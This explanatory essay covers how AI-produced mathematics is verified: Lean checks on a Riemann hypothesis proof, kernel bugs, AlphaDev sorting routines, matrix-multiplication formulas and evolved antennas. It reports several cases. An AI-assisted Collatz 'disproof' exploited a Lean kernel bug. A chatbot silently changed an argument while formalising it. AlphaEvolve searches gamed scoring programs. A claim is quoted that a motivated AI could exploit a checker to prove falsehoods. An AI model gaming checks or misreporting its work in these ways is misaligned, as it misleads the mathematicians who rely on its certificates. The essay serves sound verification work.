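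An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps. The estimate is an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes, and it holds throughout certain very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the vertical line would contradict this limit, so there are no such zeros. The zeros in question are symmetric about the line, so there are none to its left either.

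### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge a claim that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
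4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step?

Buzzard illustrates the first with a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but many readers would accept it at a glance. Lean also compiles it, because a statement can make sense without being true. A correct version would require a, b and c to be greater than zero.

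Nobody could use this mistake to pass off a bad proof of Fermat's theorem, since a false statement has no proof. But an AI system asked to prove or disprove the statement could return a one-line disproof, and Lean would certify it. As with the definitions in Gonthier's four-colour proof, a mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

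For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it long before there was a proof to judge. In words, it covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0.
- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n.
- s is not 1.

It then asserts that the real part of s is ½. The second condition removes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It relies on natural numbers starting at 0, the same convention that spoils Buzzard's version of Fermat. If they started at 1, the formula would miss −2 and the statement would be false. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there.

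Few famous problems have such a short formal statement. One that Buzzard mentions for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, so it would have no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem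 weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof is weak evidence against mistakes of that kind.

### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Lean code doesn't establish a proof until somebody compiles it, and compiling millions of lines takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

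Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks on the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on release day. Dozens of other people soon reported the same result.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits had shown in September that a bug outside the kernel could make Lean display a false proof as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used, so seeing the Riemann proof compile was not enough to rule out a trick of this kind.

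The code could also have genuinely compiled but proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. An author might define a new function, give it the zeta function's name and prove an easy fact about it. Or the code might declare the hypothesis as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A human reader would have little hope of finding where this happened in 17 million lines.

People in the Lean community therefore wrote a separate file, the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. A program called Comparator checks whether the submitted code proves exactly those statements, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms. A second, independently written tool made the same comparison. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both tools confirmed the match.

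Sutherland found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which much of Mathlib uses too. He also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, and found them identical, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question had become urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the disproof, as did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

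The disproof was worthless because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's users can define new types of object, including types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an extra type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data used, the kernel left that parameter out of the extra type and never checked it. Someone could then give the parameter an argument of the wrong type and use it to prove "False", the statement that by definition has no proof. Every other statement follows from "False", including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

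Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads a user's code checks the argument first. But a program can bypass that part and send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura, Lean's creator, rejected suggestions to forbid this, since an attacker could also write the compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

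Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

Nanoda had failed too, which was more worrying. It did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. In the disproof, the argument that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that old versions of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Two programs with unrelated bugs are very unlikely to fail together on a proof written in good faith, but they offer less protection against a search that can look for a proof on which both fail.

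Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that the episode counted against the whole approach. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, so he compared storing huge proofs for others to check to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's account, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch errors the kernel misses, but not how often it would do so in a real project, because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs.

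### Checkers with their own proofs

By October, Lean came with four extra checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and its translation con-ron, have proofs of their own correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he began the work on 30 July. His first design justified every step of every proof separately in set theory, and it was too slow to be practical. For con-leche, he had Claude write a checker and prove once that it never accepts a false statement.

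The proof relies on translating Lean's logic into sets. Each type becomes a set, and the objects of that type become its members. In Lean a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A false statement becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

Assuming set theory contains no contradiction, this rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, as well as flaws in the logic itself. Two other gaps remain. First, Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. This would affect the Riemann hypothesis only if Alpöge's code exploited the resulting fault in con-leche. Second, the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have a bug. To narrow this gap, Breitner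 used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages.

The extra safety did not cost speed. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Sutherland's log for 20 November shows how quickly people could apply these tools to a proof that had just appeared:

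| Check on the Riemann proof | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the complete proof | Accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the complete proof | Accepted | 21:19 |
| con-leche, comparing the five statements with the challenge | All match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted | About 21:55 |
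| Comparator, from start to finish | Still running at 22:05 | |

Five of the files at first exceeded the step limit of lean4lean, another separate checker, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean returned "declined" because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer copy supported it and took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland published these small complications, which makes the log more useful because readers can see that "declined" and "timed out" did not mean "rejected".

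The checkers for complete proofs read an export, a file of raw proof data that cannot run as a program. Malicious code in the original files might otherwise have interfered with the checking. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the proof, and declared "full confidence" in it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which started from Alpöge's own archive and also found no errors.

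Aaronson, writing before most of these results were in, thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. He saw no sign that this had happened here and bet that the proof would stand. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is reassuring about ordinary use so far, but the defence here did not depend on Claude's good behaviour, because any exploit would have had to work on every checker at once, including two whose authors had proved, given the assumptions above, that none exists.

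### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann proof got this attention because many people wanted to know whether it was right. Most machine-written proofs of 2026 have had much less. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once and reported that its models had spent an average of three hours on each result.

Buzzard applied his first question to this collection and found that, of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper by OpenAI's model presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations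 were complete. But a reader who sees a paper next to working Lean code could easily assume that the code certifies the paper's main theorem, which would be wrong for roughly one theorem in eight.

Three papers from the release, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Aaronson says that, among AI results more broadly, several without Lean certificates have had to be withdrawn but none with them. The October release alone gives this only weak support. If papers with Lean code had failed as often as those without, about two of them would have been retracted, so finding none could easily be luck. People may also look less hard for mistakes in a paper that comes with a certificate. The way the checking works is a better reason to trust the certified results, but it applies only once someone has asked all four questions. By mid-November nobody had done this systematically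 for OpenAI's papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

### A valid proof of a different argument

Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may not support the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this first with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof of this that began by wrongly factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but this product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without flagging the change and returned a valid proof. Lean had certified a true theorem, but the argument the user had supplied was still wrong.

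They then looked at OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The solution consists of a long paper and Lean code, and the code follows a different argument from the paper in at least two places.

One of them is a lemma about functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Given such a function F, the lemma states that an equation has a solution and limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives. This limit depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and on the first m + 5 in the Lean version.

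Both arguments split F into waves and add up what each frequency k contributes. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another |k|^m. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave's original size is at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). The product of these three factors is about 1/|k|³, and the sum of such terms is finite in two dimensions. The paper uses this bound, while the Lean code uses an auxiliary result whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴ and therefore needs one more derivative.

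Because F has derivatives of every order, the weaker estimate does not affect the final theorem in Lean, but it does mean that Lean has not checked the paper's estimate. In the other example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean version differs more substantially from the paper's. It includes an additional quantity, and its proof uses different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs referees like any other, even though they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper contains a mistake. Their reason is that nothing in the way AI systems produce such code keeps it close to the text. The system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If a step in the paper is wrong, no faithful translation of it will pass, so the system has to find a different argument. Lean's acceptance therefore shows that the theorem is true,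 but it is poor evidence that the written argument is correct.

Alpöge's release avoided this problem because there was no written argument that could conflict with the code. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this left only the Lean statement to check.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede dispute that what Alpöge released should count as a proof. In *After Math* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, they had already asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics in the way that people say it solved chess. In their blunter response to the Riemann result, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something that mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from. On their account, proof has a special authority because any competent person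 can, in principle, go back over the argument alone without having to take anyone's word. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but say that mathematicians can find and repair these because they understand the ideas.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

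Tymoczko had said much the same about the four-colour theorem in 1979, but what a sceptic has to trust has changed since then. In 1976 a sceptic had to trust particular programs on particular machines. Now anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and check it with con-leche, which took Sutherland under four minutes on a 64-thread machine. A sceptic who distrusts con-leche can use another checker or write one. This still does not give them the insight that De Toffoli and Duede want, but they need not take the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

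Much of the disagreement is about what people want a proof for. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form. Where Alpöge's theorems cover the assumption, mathematicians can now drop it without understanding the code. The certificate is worth much less to a mathematician who hoped that working on the problem would lead to new ideas. Tao (2026) had described this danger on 3 September, using the Navier–Stokes problem as the example. He wrote that solving it would hardly change weather forecasting, so much of the problem's value lay in the progress it might inspire, and a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem for that purpose.

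Defenders of the certificate do not claim that it provides understanding. The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the statement and the proof, and left other mathematicians to explain the new ideas. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results, all with Lean proofs, in order of how "digested" they were:

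- The first shows that an ideal fluid without friction can reach infinite speed in finite time. It has a proof that people can read.
- The second shows the same for a fluid with friction and no outside force. People can read the paper and follow its general strategy, but it still needs a proper rewrite.
- The third is Alpöge's, which at that point existed only in Lean.

Lean's output is the same for all three, so it doesn't show where a result belongs on this list. A proof can also be readable and still be in doubt. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

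Others began shortening and explaining Alpöge's proof at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also made a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted the shorter version. It rewrites the same argument, so it adds little independent evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it shows how much of the original was unnecessary. Rubinstein has also been writing an explanation in the language of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

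## Programs and formulas that can be tested completely

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, and its first version ran to about 17 million lines. Some machine-found results also apply to infinitely many inputs, but a short argument shows that a finite number of tests covers them all. A computer can then run every test, and nobody has to understand the result or write it out for a proof assistant. The AI company DeepMind has used its systems to find short sorting programs and formulas for multiplying matrices, both of which people can check this way.

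### How AlphaDev built sorting programs

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into pieces and call small routines that sort three, four or five items. Computers run these routines so often that saving a single machine instruction is worthwhile. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues describe how DeepMind's system AlphaDev searched for better ones. They set up the search as a game for one player:

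1. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. An instruction can copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.
2. After each turn, a computer runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted lists. This produces a score for correctness.
3. A second score rewards speed, either by penalising extra instructions or by using the program's running time.
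4. A neural network learns from earlier games which instructions are worth trying next.

One wrong instruction can ruin the whole program, so almost every sequence of instructions is useless. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs for a task, while a rival method based on random changes went through as many as 31 trillion. For lists of a fixed length, the shortest programs compared with the best human ones as follows:

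| Items | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 42 | 46 |

For practical use with five items, the team chose a 43-instruction version because it translated into more efficient C++, the language of the library they wanted to improve.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items saves one instruction through a step that Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, say "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Given items A, B and C, the routine first orders B and C so that B is no larger than C. Later, to find the smallest of the three, the human version computes the minimum of A, B and C, while AlphaDev's computes the minimum of A and B. This is safe because C cannot be smaller than B, but a programmer who read only the later lines might think C had been left out by mistake.

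### Why thirteen tests are enough

Three 32-bit whole numbers can take about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values, far too many to try. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain why testing the routines doesn't require trying them all. The routines only compare the items with each other and move them. They do no arithmetic on the items and never compare them with fixed numbers. Every comparison therefore has the same result for 10, 40, 20 as for 1, 3, 2, so the routine makes the same moves. If it sorts one of these lists correctly, it sorts the other correctly too.

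One test for each possible order is therefore enough. Three different items have six orders. If exactly two of the items are equal, there are three ways to choose the pair, and the pair can be smaller or larger than the third item, which gives six more orders. The case where all three are equal brings the total to 13. Five items have 120 orders without ties and 541 if ties are allowed.

This argument depends on what the program is allowed to do. If a routine could also check whether an item equals 7,301,442, it could pass all 13 tests and still fail on lists containing that number.

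Testers can also easily leave out cases that matter. Ullrich and Hack tested only the orders without ties, reasoning that the order of equal items makes no difference. This isn't safe for every program of the kind they searched. For example, a two-item program might have one set of instructions for when the first item is smaller and another for when it is larger. Each set copies the items, in sorted order, into two spare registers (storage slots in the processor) that start at zero, and the program then copies the registers back. This program sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but given 5, 5, it carries out neither set and returns 0, 0. The three-item routine that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties, but their test could not guarantee this. AlphaDev's tests included ties.

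The number of tests grows quickly with the length of the list:

| Items | Orders without ties | Orders with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

Testing only lists of zeros and ones, as in the last column, would save time but is not enough to validate AlphaDev's programs. By a known theorem, it is enough for a program that consists only of steps that compare two items and swap them when they are out of order. AlphaDev's programs compare and move items in separate instructions, so the theorem does not apply to them. Mankowitz and colleagues print a program of 26 instructions that correctly sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, however, it returns 2, 2, 3, 4, which is in order but has lost the 1 and duplicated the 2.

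The team then proved that testing a program on zeros and ones is enough if the program meets an extra condition on its conditional copies. For six to eight items, they searched only among programs that meet this condition. A complete test of this kind combines a computation with a proof that the computation leaves nothing out, and one proof covers every program in the class that the search produces.

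### Review before the code entered LLVM

On 24 January 2022, well before the paper came out, Marco Gelmi proposed adding the routines to the C++ standard library of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project (*Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, 2022). He told the reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the routines and gave timings on Intel, ARM and AMD processors.

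Two days later Nikolas Klauser replied with questions that the complete test could not settle. He noted that the timings for four items were "generally pretty bad" and asked whether they could be improved. He also asked why the new code applied only to whole numbers, since it looked as if it should help with decimals too. He added that he had not yet looked closely at the logic. LLVM's record of the change lists Klauser and Louis Dionne among the reviewers and dates the merge to 8 April 2022. The change was the first to these routines in more than a decade.

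The reviewers were looking at C++ code that DeepMind's team had written after working out what AlphaDev's machine instructions did. The team could have made a mistake in the rewriting, and each user's compiler turns the C++ back into instructions that may differ from the originals. The remedy is to run the complete test again on the compiled code, which takes almost no time for 541 short lists.

The library's maintainers have kept changing the code. LLVM's change log shows that Klauser simplified it in August 2024. In a later copy on Code Browser, the fast version for four items is a series of conditional swaps, which people can read and maintain without knowing how AlphaDev arrived at its instructions.

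### Speed has no complete test

The routines made LLVM's sorting up to 70 percent faster for lists of five and about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is small for long lists because most of the work there happens outside the small routines. The full results vary with the processor and the type of data. This selection shows the change in running time, so a negative number is an improvement:

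| Processor and data | 5 items | 16 items | 262,144 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit whole numbers | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit whole numbers | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit whole numbers | −73.7% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| Intel Skylake, decimals | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |

On the Intel processor, the new routines were slightly slower at sorting decimals in lists of 16 and 262,144 items. They still sorted these lists correctly, because correctness depends only on the order of the items. Speed depends on the hardware, the compiler and the data, so a benchmark covers only the combinations tested.

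Much of the improvement probably did not come from AlphaDev's new steps. For four items, its program was the same length as the best human one, yet the running time for 32-bit whole numbers on the Intel processor fell by 64 percent. Mankowitz and colleagues credit part of the gain to code without branches, which are points where the processor chooses between two paths. Processors guess which path to take, and a wrong guess slows the program. LLVM could presumably have achieved much of the gain for four items by adopting the branch-free human program.

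Program length was a good proxy for speed in some tasks but not in others. For routines that sort a fixed number of items, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98. AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists of varying length, which need branches. The correlation was −0.02 for those that sort up to four items. For those that sort up to five, it was −0.68, meaning that shorter programs tended to be slower. In a separate programming puzzle, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution ran faster than a human's 13-instruction one because it replaced multiplications with quicker additions and subtractions.

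For tasks like these, the team had to score programs by measured time. Other activity on a machine can slow a program down but rarely speeds it up, so they took many measurements and used the fifth percentile, a time faster than 95 percent of the measurements. The final comparisons used 100 machines.

### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three items. They based this on a search of roughly 10³² possible programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Within weeks, Cassio Neri published two shorter programs, with 14 and 15 instructions, in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

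The 14-instruction program saves space by repeating some of its instructions in a loop. The other has no loops or branches and uses the results of three comparisons to look up each item's position in a small table. AlphaDev worked with a limited set of instructions that did not allow this method, so the original claim can hold only for programs built from that set. Passing the 13 tests proves that a program sorts, but proving that it is the shortest possible requires ruling out every shorter program, and the answer depends on which programs are allowed.

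Ullrich and Hack defined their instruction set precisely and proved that no program with 19 instructions can sort four items, not counting the instructions that read the items from memory and write them back. The minimum is therefore 20, and adding the eight reads and writes gives 28, the length of AlphaDev's program. Their search ran on an ordinary notebook computer and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's. For three items, they could list all the shortest programs and time each one to find the fastest.

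Neri also wrote a plain C++ version for three items, which he thought others had very likely written before. Compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program has, but it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the compiler and processor.

Later tests of the routines inside complete sorting programs gave mixed results. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that adding the routines for sorting six to eight items made almost no difference to the speed of quicksort, a standard method, on random lists, but made it about 1.5 times as fast on long lists that were already sorted.

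### Checking a formula by expanding it

Algebra can check a formula for every possible input at once, whereas AlphaDev's programs needed a separate argument to show that a few lists could stand for all the others. Suppose a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is multiplied by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Each of the four entries in the product takes two multiplications (the top left is ae + bg and the top right is af + bh), so the usual method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

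Strassen gets the top right entry by adding the products a(f − h) and (a + b)h. Expanding them gives af − ah + ah + bh, which is af + bh, as required. The top left entry uses four products:

| Term | Expanded |
|---|---|
| (a + d)(e + h) | ae + ah + de + dh |
| (b − d)(g + h) | bg + bh − dg − dh |
| −(a + b)h | −ah − bh |
| d(g − e) | dg − de |

Everything cancels except ae + bg. The other two entries work the same way. The letters can stand for any numbers, so this short calculation proves that the method works for all matrices of this size. The calculation only adds whole-number coefficients, so it involves no rounding.

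The letters can also stand for smaller matrices, because the method never swaps the order of a multiplication, which can change the result when multiplying matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the arrangement, and again to multiply the blocks themselves, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method.

In 2022 DeepMind used AlphaTensor to look for better formulas. Like AlphaDev, it played a single-player game. The game started from a table of all the coefficients that a correct formula must produce, and each move subtracted the contribution of one multiplication. The game ended when only zeros were left, which proved that the moves formed a correct formula. For 4 × 4 matrices the table has 4,096 entries, of which 64 start at one and the rest at zero.

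AlphaTensor found a formula with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which computers use for some tasks. The formula fails with ordinary numbers because it leaves terms with a coefficient of 2, which counts as zero only in that arithmetic. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite and improve programs, found a formula with 48 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers, though it needs complex coefficients, which involve the square root of −1.

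### The 48-multiplication formula since 2025

Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the complex numbers from its formula in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that the product of two matrices stays the same if the first is multiplied on the right by a matrix V and the second on the left by the inverse of V. Changes of this kind turn one correct formula into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found a change that makes every coefficient an ordinary fraction.

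| Formula for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method used twice | 49 | All the number systems below |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any system where one can divide by 2 |

*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) shows that changes of this kind cannot turn all the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's formula into whole numbers. Such changes cannot even remove the complex numbers from another 48-multiplication formula.

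Expanding a formula proves that it is correct, but not that it is new. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention in a footnote that somebody had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve.

Nor does it show that the formula saves any time. Every formula also needs additions and other small operations, and the first version without complex numbers needed 315 of them. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, have since reduced this to 204. They also give the approximate number of operations for multiplying large n × n matrices by using each method repeatedly:

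- The 2025 version takes 10.84 × n^2.7925.
- The 2026 version takes 7.375 × n^2.7925.
- A standard form of Strassen's method takes 6 × n^2.8074.

The new formula has a smaller power of n than Strassen's method but a larger constant, so it needs fewer operations only when the matrices are large enough. By these estimates, the threshold is about 10¹⁷ rows for the 2025 version, too many for any computer to store, and about a million rows for the 2026 version. Further rewriting lowers the constant to 5.67 but adds conversion steps, while a similar method lowers Strassen's constant to 5.

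Computers also round decimals after each step, so two mathematically correct formulas can give answers that differ in accuracy. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version of the 48-multiplication formula that loses less accuracy to rounding. People have to analyse or measure accuracy, like speed, separately from correctness.

### Searches that exploit the scoring program

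Many problems have no finite check as clean as these. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For each problem, a person wrote a scoring program. A language model then produced variations on the highest-scoring programs so far, the scoring program ranked them, and the cycle repeated. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to most of the problems and improved on several.

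The mathematicians also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the scoring program. One kind of gap appeared when a condition had to hold everywhere but the program tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. An intensive search can turn up such a function, just as it can turn up a "sorting" program that returns an empty list.

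AlphaDev's 13 lists are also a small sample of the possible inputs, but they are enough because of a proof that any program that handles them correctly will handle every other input correctly. There is no such proof for the eleven points and the rest of the interval. Someone could supply one by proving a limit on how far the function can fall between neighbouring points, or by checking the finished function with exact algebra.

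The search also learned to exploit scoring that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. AI agents that run alignment experiments can exploit their scoring too. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the design of the scoring program strongly affects the quality of the results.

However, a less strict scoring program sometimes guides a search better. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more obvious count of how many touch, because the distance-based score improved as arrangements got closer to a solution. A high distance-based score doesn't prove that the cylinders touch, so the final answer needs a separate check.

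For one problem, the study went from a pattern found by search to a proof for every case. The problem concerns a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and the coordinates wrap around. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many primes that are one more than a multiple of 4. The resulting set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count.

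Another AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof covering every such prime, and the mathematicians compared its formula with the counts for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, Deep Think could give only an approximate size, so the mathematicians had no exact number to compare with the counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they had to check it by hand.

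## Evolved antennas and other hardware, built and measured

A computer can show that a sorting program is right by running it on every case that matters, or that a formula is right by expanding it, but engineers have to build and measure an antenna because a simulation only predicts how it will behave. NASA did this for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites that it launched on 22 March 2006. One of the antennas on board was a short, crookedly bent wire whose shape came from a computer search.

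### The requirements and the hand-designed helix

Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kilograms and had one antenna on top and another underneath. NASA first planned a stretched orbit about 35,000 kilometres above Earth, from which the satellites would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, give the main requirements:

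| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain from 40° to 80° away from straight up | At least 0 dBic, all the way round |
| Standing wave ratio when transmitting (8,470 MHz) | Below 1.2 |
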